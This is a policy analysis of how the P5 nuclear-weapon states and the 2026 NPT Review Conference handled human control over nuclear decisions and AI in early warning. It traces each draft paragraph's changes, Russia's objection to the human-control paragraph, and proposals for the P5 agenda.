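A joint P5 statement can survive a change of government in one of the five states, but nothing in the process ensures that it will. In September 2016 the five reaffirmed their moratoria on nuclear test explosions and described them as responsible international behaviour. Ten years later the US Mission to the United Nations advertised an event by calling the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*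 (2026).

### Since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the leaders' statement. Western governments decided not to continue normal relations with Moscow, and the senior officials stopped meeting. Countryman wrote in March 2025 that officials two levels lower had taken over, met less often, and discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction. Their meetings were the only meaningful talks between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts. Some participants found them more substantive than the senior meetings, which is plausible, since a specialist can explain a procedure in more detail than a deputy minister can. But specialists cannot commit their governments to anything new without instructions.

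The governments have published little about what the officials discussed.

| Chair | Meetings on the public record | What the governments disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2023–24 | Riyadh, 29 February 2024; Geneva, 23 July 2024 | Date, place and participants |
| China, 2024–25 | Dubai, 4 December 2024 | A "candid discussion on nuclear doctrines" |
| United Kingdom, from September 2025 | Two, the later one in December 2025 | Exchanges on doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps to reduce it |
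| France, from summer 2026 | New York, week of 5 October 2026 | Nothing |

The Dubai entry comes from a one-paragraph notice from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China Chaired a P5 meeting on Nuclear Doctrines* (2024). According to the notice, the five states found the discussion useful for avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. The British entry comes from the United Kingdom's national report to the 2026 Review Conference. Russia described the Geneva meeting as the last in a series, so the Russian chairmanship evidently included events not mentioned in the two press releases.

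On 27 April 2026, before France took over as chair, its foreign minister told the Review Conference that France would ask the five to discuss measures to reduce strategic risks, a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, the test-ban treaty, and talks on strategic stability that might lead to a new security framework. AI was not on this list, although it would fit under strategic risks. The October meeting took place on the fringes of the UN General Assembly's First Committee. Diplomats speaking anonymously to the Arms Control Association described it as a consultation on doctrines and postures. As of early December, it was the only publicly known meeting under the French chair.

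The five have traditionally issued a joint statement before a Review Conference. In March 2026 Countryman doubted that they could even repeat the sentence on nuclear war, because each would again want to add explanatory text. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States repeated it without France and the United Kingdom, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they set out no steps for managing those risks. It lists the statement's other main points as UN reform, oil production and criticism of the International Criminal Court.

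So the sentence itself was probably not the obstacle. The talks may have been held at too low a level, since the three presidents could settle in one meeting what officials several ranks below them could not. It may also have been difficult to publish anything jointly with Russia while Britain and France support Ukraine. If so, a P5 sentence on AI would have met the same difficulty however it was worded.

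### Has AI been on the agenda?

The published record of the P5 process does not mention AI or early warning. Neither subject appears in the joint statements from 2009 onwards, the briefings on the Beijing and London conferences, the Paris communiqué, the 2024 readouts or Britain's report on its two meetings.

Most of the talks are confidential, so someone may have raised the subject without it becoming public. The Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025) states that the process does not include discussion of AI and nuclear weapons. But it describes the process as a dialogue between "experts and young scholars", which fits the Young Professionals Network, an unofficial offshoot, better than the meetings of officials. Sahil Shah made a narrower claim in April 2026, in his commentary on Britain for the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT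 Review Conference* (2026). He wrote that the five lacked "structured" engagement on how AI is changing relations among nuclear-armed states, which does not rule out passing remarks.

The five states may well have discussed AI in the P5 process. The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 included a promise to keep a human "in the loop", and the five discussed one another's doctrines in the years that followed. An American official who presented the full review would have read that promise to Russian and Chinese counterparts. It is not known whether anyone asked what the promise meant for a warning centre.

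Non-government experts from the five countries have gone further in meetings convened since 2021 by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), they gave one session to AI in nuclear command, control and communications in December 2023 and returned to the subject online the following June. They then made it the focus of a two-day meeting in Geneva on 5 and 6 December 2024, which began the day after officials had met in Dubai to talk about doctrine. The organisers' summary, *High level roundtable interface between artificial intelligence and nuclear command*, records that the experts generally welcomed recent affirmations of human control. It also includes several conflicting views, and the organisers did not present it as a consensus. The roundtable shows that specialists from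 all five countries can discuss the subject together, but none of them could speak for a government.

### Proposals for the agenda

Several proposals call for the five to make joint declarations. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted calls for them to discuss AI in nuclear command and control and to issue a joint statement. Countryman wanted all five to adopt the 2024 Chinese-American principle on human control and then put it into practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for responsible use of AI in the nuclear domain* treats joint declarations by the five as a first step towards a wider agreement, and would add principles of transparency and explainability.

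Silicon UK's *US Urges No AI Control Of Nuclear Weapons* reported that a senior American official had publicly called on China and Russia to join the United States, Britain and France in pledging that only humans would decide on nuclear use. Each of the five has now endorsed human control in at least one setting, so a joint commitment on that decision is the easiest thing for them to agree on, though it would also do the least for early warning.

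An exchange of policies would require less agreement and could cover more. Nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states increasingly discuss human control, but SIPRI found limited clarity about national positions on it. Each of the five governments could circulate its existing promise, explain it briefly and take questions, following the procedure they used for doctrine in 2019. A Chinese official could ask whether the American word "informing" covers the classification of a radar track, and an American official could ask whether Russia's promise of "decisive human involvement" applies before the president hears of an attack.

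Shah suggests two formats that would make such an exchange less scripted. In one, each state presents its understanding of another's doctrine and capabilities, and the other state says where that understanding is right or wrong. In the other, the five work through an imaginary crisis and describe in general terms what they would do at each stage. Shah proposed these formats for discussing doctrine, but both would also suit warning. Officials could start with an alert from one satellite that the software rates as highly reliable, and explain what people would check before calling the head of state.

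Secrecy would limit what the five states could tell each other. If a government named the second sensor its crews consult, an adversary would know what to jam. British ministers keep such details from their own Parliament and are unlikely to share them with Russia. A useful exchange would therefore have to stay general. A state might be able to say that it always requires evidence from two kinds of sensor, or that an officer's silence never counts as confirmation, without saying where the sensors are or how they work. The other states could not verify either statement, but they could ask about it again at the next meeting and learn something if the answer changed.

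Shah also recommends that the five bring technologists into their delegations, perhaps set up a working group, and agree on minimum standards that include meaningful human control over relevant systems. Adding technologists would take little effort and is overdue, because diplomats who specialise in doctrine may not know what to ask about a trained model. Agreeing on standards is more ambitious. It would have to come at the end of the working group's efforts, because Shah recommends elsewhere in the same commentary that the five describe risks and map gaps in existing arrangements before prescribing anything.

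*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) goes further and calls on the nuclear-weapon states to agree swiftly to a moratorium on integrating high-risk AI models, while unofficial talks examine practical ways to assure human oversight. The five would need a common test of which models are high-risk and some reason to trust one another to comply, but the P5 process has no arrangements for verification. A swift agreement seems very unlikely, given how long the glossary took.

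Countryman's list of topics includes a more promising idea that does not depend on AI. Experts have worked unofficially on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a state examines its own procedures for preventing accidental nuclear war. Countryman proposes that all five states conduct these reviews using a common procedure and publish the results. No state would inspect another, and each could decide what to keep secret. If the common procedure included false alarms, missed launches and the independence of human checks, the reviews would directly cover early warning. A government could publish only a short, reassuring report, but the others could question even that.

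### Is the forum worth using?

The P5 process includes the right governments, since every state whose warning system could set off a war between two of the five takes part. Emmanuelle Maitre, who wrote on France for the European Leadership Network series, argues that most of the work has to stay confidential so that officials can speak openly about sensitive matters. Maitre also regards keeping the group together as a confidence-building measure in itself, and favours proposing measures that have no chance today in the hope that the other states will become interested later.

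The five states have shown modest signs of interest. ExchangeMonitor's *NPT review conference president urges sustained dialogue among nuclear powers* (2026) reports that Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided over the 2026 Review Conference, saw a growing shared interest among the five in nuclear risk reduction. Shah reported that Russia, and to a lesser extent China, had resisted new measures but had recently been willing to discuss specific types of tools. The US administration told Congress in March 2026 that it planned to engage Russia and China through the P5 process.

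Shah, however, calls the doctrinal exchanges "largely static" and finds that discussion of risk has mostly gone no further than naming its causes, on which the five are unlikely to agree. Officials lack political mandates to go beyond description. Shah adds that the process is a consultative forum, and that treating it as a negotiating body will overload it. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), finds no tangible results on arms control and disarmament since the process began.

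Countryman's change of tone is perhaps the most telling, because he had supported the process. In March 2025 he urged Britain to hold nine or ten meetings during its year as chair and to bring back the senior officials for the last one. Britain had held two by the time it reported to the Review Conference. In March 2026 he wrote in the European Leadership Network series that recent consultations had produced "virtually no visible accomplishments" and that neither China nor Britain had shown enough ambition. China also used the group as a reason to avoid direct talks with Washington.

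Both sides could be right, because they judge the process by different standards. A private meeting of experts is a good place to find out what another state means by human control, and Countryman had advised the five not to make joint statements the main aim of each session. But other NPT parties cannot hold the five to an unpublished commitment, and the next government can easily forget it. A public promise about warning would require instructions to the experts from their capitals, then a meeting of principals to approve the text, as in December 2021.

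France could start the first part of this without involving any of the five states' leaders. It could ask each state to circulate its existing promise on human control, invite a technologist to the next session, and propose a few warning terms for a third edition of the glossary. A refusal by one state could still block any of these steps. The Shenzhen summit has also given three of the five another place to discuss nuclear risk, where France has no say over the agenda.

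## What happened to the human-control paragraph at the 2026 Review Conference?

The 2026 Review Conference got further with AI than the P5 process has, because its delegates negotiated over a written text. The conference president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, included a paragraph on human control in his first draft of a final document on 6 May and kept it through two revisions. He removed it between 17 and 21 May, after Russia objected. The conference failed on 22 May over a separate dispute about Iran. No known version of the paragraph mentioned early warning.

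### Little agreed language to build on

Delegates could borrow very little on AI from earlier NPT texts. The 2022 draft had one passage on disruptive technologies and cyber capacities, but it covered new technology in general and lost any standing when Russia blocked consensus.

Viet could not present anything delegations had said about AI at the preparatory sessions of 2023 to 2025 as already accepted by the parties. In 2024 the chair put a summary of the debate on the record, but Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) reports that Russia insisted on a footnote denying that it reflected consensus, and the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024) itself states that it "is not agreed language". The 2025 session adopted neither recommendations for the Review Conference nor a decision on improving the review process, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee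 concludes without adopting recommendations* (2026).

The most recent text with wide support was in the Mexican resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in late 2025. Disarmament campaigners wanted more than human control. Before the conference, Reaching Critical Will recommended that nuclear-armed states keep AI out of their command, control and communications altogether, a much stricter limit than anything in Viet's drafts.

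### From weapons to decisions

Viet circulated his first text, the zero draft, midway through the second week, which gave delegates 16 days to argue over the wording. In 2022, delegates had not seen a comparable draft until the final week (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*).

Under paragraph 61 of the zero draft, the conference would have called for "the effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times" and for "transparent and evidence-based discussions" among the parties to build confidence. It would also have asked the parties to work towards measures against the risks of emerging technologies, such as entanglement between nuclear and conventional forces and "interference in communications and command and control". The paragraph did not mention AI by name.

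The full wording comes from two unsigned comparisons of the drafts, both titled *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026) and posted online with a notice that the content was unverified. One compares the zero draft with the first revision, Rev.1, and the other compares Rev.1 with Rev.2. Some of their paragraph numbers are muddled, but their wording matches where named sources quote the same passages. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) confirms the phrase about human control over nuclear weapons, and the United Nations confirms the two examples of risk. Several long extracts from Rev.1 in the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* also match.

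The phrase "control over nuclear weapons" is broad enough to cover who holds the warheads, where they are aimed and who can launch them. But radars and warning satellites are not nuclear weapons, so the phrase leaves them out, as does a pledge that covers only the decision to use the weapons. It can reasonably be argued that people don't really control a weapon if a machine tells them when to fire it, but the governments with the weapons would have decided whether to accept that argument.

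Human control nevertheless had unusually broad support, according to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026), a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. Supporters included the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, along with Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. These supporters disagree about much else. South Korea, for example, relies on American nuclear weapons for protection, while Mexico wants all nuclear weapons banned.

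Some delegations thought the zero draft was too weak. The Arms Control Association reported that several wanted it to require human control specifically over decisions on using nuclear weapons. Several also thought it did too little to address AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

Rev.1, which Viet circulated on 13 May, partly met both of their requests. The conference would now have called for "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons", and the passage on emerging technologies now included the words "in particular artificial intelligence". The Arms Control Association attributes the mention of AI to the states that had pressed for it. The phrase "decisions to employ" appears only in the unsigned comparisons, but it is probably genuine, since several states had asked for wording on use decisions only days earlier.

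If so, the states that wanted a stronger text may have ended up with a narrower one. They had asked Viet to include a requirement about decisions, and he seems to have replaced the reference to weapons with it. The new wording then has more force for a president's choice, but it covers earlier steps only if someone can show that they are part of deciding.

Rev.1 also resembles the 2022 working paper by the United States, United Kingdom and France. Both contain the phrase "control and involvement", and both use the military term "employ" or "employment" instead of "use". But the three governments had promised human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" their decisions. Rev.1 had neither verb, and "informing" is the one that covers early warning. If the drafter borrowed the wording from the 2022 paper, they must have known that the original sentence included both verbs.

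All five nuclear-weapon states had endorsed human control in some form, but only three had accepted a promise about informing the decision. Viet sensibly left that promise out because he wanted wording that no state would have to block. He also added a clause welcoming the nuclear-weapon states' own statements "to this effect", which let each of them read the paragraph as praise for its existing policy.

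That clause offered one indirect way to address early warning. The statements it welcomed presumably included the 2022 pledge, so an advocate could have argued that the conference had also welcomed the pledge's promise about informing decisions. The argument is weak because "to this effect" refers to decisions on use, and a government could have answered that the conference welcomed only the part of the pledge about those decisions.

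### Interference with command and control

The zero draft's second example of risk was interference with another state's systems, whereas human control limits what a state does with its own. Interference could include jamming a radar link or feeding false data to a warning centre. This clause came closer to early warning than anything else in the paragraph, but Viet listed interference only as a risk for future measures to address and did not propose to forbid it.

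The other example, entanglement, also affects warning. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, explains that a state may interpret a cyberattack on its conventional command systems as an attack on its nuclear forces if the two are connected. The same problem arises with satellites that watch for both conventional and nuclear missiles. An enemy might blind one to win a regional battle, and its owner might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

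Viet cut both examples from Rev.2, which he circulated on 17 May. According to the *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, he also removed the opening sentence, in which the conference noted concern about recent developments. The call for human control became a call for its "full and effective" maintenance. Nobody had defined effective control, so it is hard to say what full control would have added, although the new wording sounds firmer.

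A new clause referred to maximising the benefits of emerging technologies "to the disarmament and non-proliferation regime", which presumably meant uses such as checking whether states keep to an agreement. It did not endorse AI for warning or military planning. The three Western nuclear-weapon states had complained in October 2025 that the Mexican resolution neglected the benefits of AI, and the clause may have been meant to address that complaint. Nobody has said publicly who asked for it.

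By 17 May, the parties had a paragraph that named AI, called for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and proposed talks on measures to reduce the risks. It no longer mentioned attacks on the systems that supply a leader with information.

### Alert levels and time to decide

The wording that could have done most for early warning was in paragraph 59 of the zero draft, which was separate from the human-control paragraph and was not about technology. In it, the conference would have called on the nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war by miscalculation or accident. The dozen or so suggested measures included keeping forces at the "lowest feasible levels of alert", giving leaders more time to decide, and agreeing to notify one another and exchange data.

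All three measures would help with a false alarm, whether the error comes from a trained model, an older program or a tired officer. Forces on lower alert take longer to fire, so a leader has less reason to decide within the first ten minutes. With more time, a crew can compare its satellite data with radar. Notice of test launches would prevent some false alarms.

The line about time also went beyond the 2022 working paper, in which the three Western governments described a process that already gave their leaders "sufficient time". To increase that time, a state would have to change something, perhaps by giving up its plans to launch on warning. The items on the list were only suggestions, however, and in Rev.1 Viet added "without prejudice to national security" at the end, which any government could have used to decline any of them. The list otherwise changed little in Rev.1 and Rev.2.

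It was dropped in Rev.3. In *One Day To Go*, Elbahtimy (2026) reports that the references to alert levels and to notification and data exchange were gone. The conference now only called on the five to "explore voluntary measures" and reminded them that "there are no one-size-fits-all measures". Elbahtimy does not mention the line about decision time, but the United Nations summary of the last draft does not include it either, so Viet probably removed it with the others.

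The United Nations summary gives a more favourable account of the last draft, describing its references to crisis communications and contacts between armed forces as more developed. But both were already in the zero draft, and both are easier for a military to accept than a change in how quickly it can fire. Viet did give more prominence to the declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought by moving it from the preamble to the first operative paragraph, but all five nuclear-weapon states had already agreed to that declaration in January 2022.

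### Four days out of public view

The open debate on Rev.2 never reached the human-control paragraph. On Monday 18 May, Viet invited comments clause by clause, beginning with the preamble. The automatic transcript of that afternoon's meeting, in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), starts at the twelfth of 19 preambular clauses. Cameroon and Mexico objected that "peaceful means" had replaced "diplomatic means" in a clause about compliance. Other delegations disagreed about adding a phrase on conformity with the treaty to a clause that copied the treaty's words.

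After two full sessions, delegations had not finished the preamble, and human control was in paragraph 59 of the main text. On Tuesday Viet moved the talks behind closed doors, which Elbahtimy notes shut out non-governmental observers and international organisations as well as the cameras. Viet was right that going clause by clause wasn't working, since delegations trade concessions across subjects and cannot do that one clause at a time. But with the doors closed, nobody outside the room heard the discussion that ended with the paragraph's removal.

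Rev.3 came out early on Thursday 21 May. Viet had cut the main text from 93 paragraphs to 45 and removed the whole paragraph on human control. Elbahtimy found only a mention of "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", in a list of topics for risk reduction. The phrase didn't name AI or set an aim for the discussions, so a government could satisfy it by taking part in any such discussion.

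The table shows how both sets of wording changed. For the first three drafts it relies mainly on the unsigned comparisons.

| Draft | Human control | AI by name | Interference in command and control | Alert levels and decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May | Over nuclear weapons | No | Listed as a risk | Both suggested |
| Rev.1, 13 May | Over decisions to employ them | Yes | Listed as a risk | Both suggested, without prejudice to national security |
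| Rev.2, 17 May | Over decisions to employ them | Yes | Absent | As in Rev.1 |
| Rev.3, 21 May | Absent | No | Absent | Alert levels absent; decision time probably absent |
| Rev.4, 22 May | Absent | No | Absent | Probably both absent |

Not everyone dates the loss to Rev.3. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, places it a day later, in the last draft. Rauf is a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, and he had compared the last two drafts paragraph by paragraph for diplomats in Vienna, so his account deserves some weight. (He calls the last draft CRP.4, as Elbahtimy does, while the United Nations calls it Rev.4.)

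Elbahtimy is more likely to be right about the date. He described Rev.3 on the day it appeared and quoted both the deleted words and their replacement. The United Nations found the same replacement phrase in the last draft, which suggests that the passage did not change overnight. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) also lists the notable deletions of the final night, which include nuclear sharing (the stationing of American weapons in allied countries), North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, but not human control. Rauf may have combined changes from two consecutive drafts, since both came out within about a day.

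### Russia, or all five?

These accounts name only Russia as an opponent of the paragraph. Sethi and Samudra report that Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary and that the text then disappeared. Rauf writes that Russia "alone" had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and control in earlier drafts. One objection was enough to remove the paragraph because the conference president needed consensus.

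Sethi and Samudra nonetheless end by blaming the nuclear-armed states collectively, arguing that these states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use open as a "bargaining chip" for later negotiations. Their evidence doesn't quite support this, because the only objection they report is Russia's. Holding the issue back for bargaining would also be odd, because in their national reports for the same conference, Russia, the United States and France had each just restated or recalled a commitment to human involvement without asking for anything in return.

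There is better evidence that the five acted together on other subjects. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, write that they "worked together to methodically eliminate" specific commitments on the number and role of their nuclear weapons. In July, Kimball made the same charge about passages that would have committed them to disarmament negotiations. Neither account applies the charge to AI, though a reader could easily apply it to the human-control paragraph because all these deletions happened in the same two weeks and weakened the same part of the document.

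The other four may not have been keen on the paragraph either. The United States, Britain and France had voted against the Mexican resolution seven months earlier, while insisting that they supported human control. No published account describes them or China as defending the paragraph after Russia objected, though they may have done so in private. But the United States concentrated on Iran and nuclear testing, and a government that has already made its own pledge loses little when a collective one is dropped.

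The paragraph was most likely removed because Russia objected and the other four P5 states did not insist on keeping it. The evidence for this is better than the evidence that all five rejected the wording, but it rests on two secondary accounts of talks that were partly closed. If only Russia objected, a sponsor who wants to try again needs either wording that Moscow can accept or a forum where Moscow has no veto, rather than the different idea that a rejection by all five would require.

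Viet's editing may have made the human-control paragraph harder to accept. The earlier drafts read like declarations, with the conference noting, recognising and calling for things. In Rev.3 he rewrote the main text as a list of decisions, opening with "States parties to the Treaty decide to". A state that could tolerate a general call for human control might have been less willing to accept it as a decision. This is a guess, and Russia had already objected before the change.

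### The Iran paragraph

The conference failed over another part of the text. Viet had tried to balance the two sides in the zero draft. One passage expressed concern that the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, which lets the agency inspect Iran's nuclear material. Another noted the "grave concerns expressed" at attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, which Israel and the United States had bombed. The United States objected to the passage about the attacks, and Iran objected to being singled out.

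Viet dropped the passage about the attacks in Rev.1. Rev.3 added the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". In the last draft, it was in paragraph 15, the only paragraph Viet left in brackets to mark it as unsettled. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it and complained that the text no longer mentioned the attacks.

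By the evening of 22 May neither side had moved. Viet could have put the draft to the conference and made one of them block it in public, but he announced that he would not. He later told reporters that nobody had blocked consensus, because there had been none to block. He also said Iran was a very important reason for the failure but not the only one. Elbahtimy agrees that other disputes could still have prevented agreement on the text, and found many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether it passed.

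Resolving the Iran dispute would not have restored the human-control paragraph. In the closing meeting, the United States said it had been ready to join a consensus on Rev.4, and Russia regretted that Viet had not put the draft to a decision. Both were prepared to accept a document that did not mention AI. If the conference had succeeded, its final document would have contained only the phrase about discussions of emerging technologies on this subject.

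That success might even have been a setback for supporters of human control. Later conferences refer back to what earlier ones adopted, so a government could have cited the general phrase as the most that the parties would accept. Neither wording now has any standing. A sponsor can start again from the Rev.2 wording, though an opponent can fairly reply that the president deleted it.

### Questions about national reports

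Viet's plan for questioning the nuclear-weapon states about their national reports might have been more useful for early warning than the human-control paragraph. Under Rev.3, each of the five would have had its own open plenary session, with interactive discussion, at every Review Conference. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs would have collected questions from the parties in advance and circulated them. Elbahtimy considered this the most concrete part of the draft, and one that the five had been reluctant to accept.

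The national reports contain some of the latest official statements on human control. Any party, not only the other four nuclear-weapon states, could have asked how those statements apply to a warning centre. The delegations might have read out prepared answers that revealed little, but they would have had to say something about warning in front of the other parties, who could have asked again five years later.

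The resistance began before this conference. According to Reaching Critical Will, Russia had described proposals for more transparency as an attempt to turn the review process into "a tool for oversight and coercion". China argued that standardised reports would favour states that were already stronger. France used to support greater openness, but announced in 2026 that it would stop disclosing details of its arsenal.

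On the last night Viet cut the plan back. The revised draft limited the obligation to the next review cycle, dropped the requirement for interactive discussion, and said the sessions would take place in a "private plenary", a term it did not define. Elbahtimy thinks it probably meant excluding international organisations, regional bodies and civil society. Rauf complained that this left the transparency mechanism without transparency.

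Privacy might have drawn franker answers to questions about warning systems, because officials are less guarded when journalists are absent. The five already talk privately in the P5 process, but the other parties have no way to hear the answers there. A private session with all the parties present would have let them hear, although campaigners and reporters would have had to rely on what delegates told them afterwards.

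On the final afternoon, the United States tried to save paragraphs 37 to 43, on strengthening the review process, by proposing to move them into a separate decision. Japan supported the idea. Russia rejected it, and China replied that the conference could not pick out one part of a package. Viet found no consensus, so the sessions on national reports were not adopted, and neither was the rest of the package. At least one nuclear-weapon state had been willing to accept the sessions without getting what it wanted on Iran.

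Non-nuclear states can still ask for the reports, though a request in a working paper is not binding. One working paper for the conference, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), calls on the nuclear-weapon states to report on disarmament to the preparatory session in 2028.

The parties did agree to hold preparatory sessions in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, and the next Review Conference in New York in 2031. The Netherlands and several other states had proposed holding the conference a year earlier, with one fewer preparatory session, but found too little support. NPT parties therefore cannot adopt a final document on human control before 2031, although any of them can add early warning to the Rev.2 wording and submit it as a working paper in Vienna in 2028.

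## What will Russia accept, and why did it object in 2026?

Anyone who resubmits the human-control paragraph in 2028 will need Russia's agreement, but Russia's conduct looks contradictory. In a March 2026 national report, it assured the other NPT parties that people play the decisive part in its nuclear affairs. In May, its delegation objected to a similar line in the conference draft and, according to Sethi and Samudra, called it unnecessary. The most likely explanation is that Russia is willing to describe its own nuclear command but does not want a conference to set a standard for it. Russia's March assurance is also looser than the Western promise of 2022 and does not clearly extend to early warning.

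### What Russia wrote about itself

Nikolai Sokov, who wrote the European Leadership Network's commentary on Russia, dates the advance version of the report to 2 March. Strategic Simplicity quotes the English version of its passage on human control, which is three sentences long. Russia first recalls that, under its published doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It then promises "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" at all times, with the country's top military and political leaders keeping strict control. Finally, it calls this approach an "absolute constant" against a background of technological progress, the passage's closest reference to AI.

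An advocate could argue that this includes early warning. "The field of nuclear weapons" is wider than the decision to use them, and a leader exercising judgment in a crisis has to judge information such as a report of an attack.

The narrower reading is safer, though. Russia mentions only the president and the highest leaders, not duty officers or advisers, and it uses no equivalent of the Western word "informing". The word "decisive" is also weaker than it seems, because a human judgment is decisive if the president makes the final decision, even if software classified the signals and ranked the responses.

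Elsewhere in the report, Russia uses "control" to mean custody of nuclear weapons. It has stationed some in Belarus, and critics ask whether this breaks the NPT's ban on transferring them. Russia answers that it keeps control centralised in all cases and does not pass it to anyone.

The translation is also uncertain. The Arms Control Association's machine translation of the passage on human judgment uses "strict oversight", while the other version uses "strict control". Both probably translate the Russian word *kontrol'*, which can mean either. Control would let leaders change a warning centre's result, not just check that others run the centre properly.

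### Who decides, and on what evidence

The nuclear doctrine that President Putin approved on 19 November 2024 reserves the decision on nuclear use for the president (Russian Federation, 2024). The conditions that could lead to such use include reliable information that an enemy has launched ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies. Another condition, new in 2024, is reliable information that a large number of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off and are crossing the border.

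Early warning therefore has a formal place in Russian doctrine, because a detected launch can justify a nuclear response before anything lands. A person or program has to judge whether the information is reliable, but Russia does not specify who or what does this in either the doctrine or the quoted passage of its national report. The condition on drones and aircraft makes the judgment harder. Ukraine regularly sends large numbers of drones into Russia, so crews have to tell a conventional raid from the start of a nuclear attack, and a military would be tempted to automate the sorting of so many tracks.

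### Moscow's case against separate risk measures

On 5 May, the day before Viet circulated the first conference draft, Belousov (2026), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, addressed nuclear risk in general. He argued that the danger comes from conflict among the nuclear powers, and that Western governments cause that conflict by infringing on others' core interests. Until states remove these root causes, he said, "none of the models for reducing nuclear danger can be viable". He dismissed the Western emphasis on reducing strategic risks as "ostentatious rhetoric".

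The argument has some force, because a government that expects an attack will find a false alarm more believable, whatever checks its crews carry out. But this is also the best reason to have good checks while relations are bad. Russia also doesn't apply the argument consistently. Its national report lists measures it will continue despite the state of relations, including notifications, communication lines and its pledge not to target other nuclear powers. Sokov writes that Moscow strongly supports direct links between governments and militaries, as well as advance notice of missile launches, but offers little else.

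Russia also argues that transparency does not reliably reduce strategic risk and, if ill-considered, could increase it. This is easy to defend for early warning, where details about sensors would help an attacker. Russian officials also worry about American missile defence. In *Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации*, a statement to the UN Disarmament Commission two weeks before the conference, Vorontsov (2026) criticised the planned Golden Dome system and its interceptors in space. A military that fears the United States could strike first and then intercept any surviving missiles fired in response has a reason to keep its rivals unsure how well it can detect such a strike.

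The human-control paragraph required no such disclosure. The first draft called for "transparent and evidence-based discussions", and Russia probably disliked the word "transparent", but a delegation could have taken part without describing any of its country's radars.

Russia's refusal to adopt new risk-reduction measures through the five nuclear-weapon states matters more for the P5 process. Russia's national report states this refusal clearly, according to *Strategic Simplicity*, and Sokov writes that Russia has been reluctant to discuss risk in depth with the group. Russia has still chaired the process and exchanged doctrines there. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Moscow researcher on nuclear policy, told Nosenko (2026), in *Concluding the review of the 11th NPT Review Conference*, that the rifts between the three Western states and the other two were too deep to expect constructive initiatives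 from the five. France's plan to discuss risk-reduction measures will run into Russia's refusal, but a request that each state explain its existing promise might not.

In a June interview with Chernenko (2026), *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*, Belousov blamed American and Israeli actions and political disputes for the conference's lack of a final document. At a seminar that month co-hosted by the PIR Center (2026), a Moscow think tank, he said the main division was between the nuclear-weapon states and those who want immediate, unconditional disarmament. The PIR Center's account of the seminar does not mention AI. Human control may therefore have been a minor matter for the Russian delegation. If so, a simple explanation of its objection is more likely than an elaborate one.

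### Human control on each state's own terms

Russia's views on military AI better explain the word "unnecessary". Russia set them out in *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*, a submission to the UN Secretary-General that followed a December 2024 General Assembly resolution. The submission covers AI in weapons and military equipment generally and does not discuss nuclear forces.

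In it, Russia argues that existing international law already applies in full to such systems, that there are no convincing grounds for new limits, and that talks on rules of conduct or "responsible" use are premature. It objects that the Western idea of responsible use rests on disputed criteria not found in international law. Vorontsov made the same case against new limits in April 2026 and noted that Russia had voted against a later resolution on the subject.

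Russia accepts human control as an important constraint and holds that a person always remains responsible for a decision to use force. But it wants each state to choose the form of control. It says a human operator or a "higher-level control system" should be able to change how the equipment works or switch it off. It also counts limiting the types of target, training operators, testing under realistic conditions, and checking how a factory makes and discards components as ways to exercise control.

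This definition is so wide that a government could claim human control over warning software because engineers had tested it well, even if no officer ever examined its alerts. Giving an officer ninety seconds to reject a label would more than satisfy it. It isn't clear whether the "higher-level control system" must include a person. A staffed command post would fit the phrase, but another program might too.

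Russia also lists ways to reduce the risks of military AI, including giving priority to its use in collecting and processing information for military decisions. It presents this as one of the safer uses of AI, though Western critics of AI in nuclear command often consider it dangerous. Russia adds that AI can reduce errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state, or by moral and religious attitudes. That may be true when a radar crew is tired, but in 1983 an officer's doubts stopped a false alarm. The Russian argument resembles the American one about faster and better information, so Moscow would probably join Washington in refusing a ban on AI in early warning.

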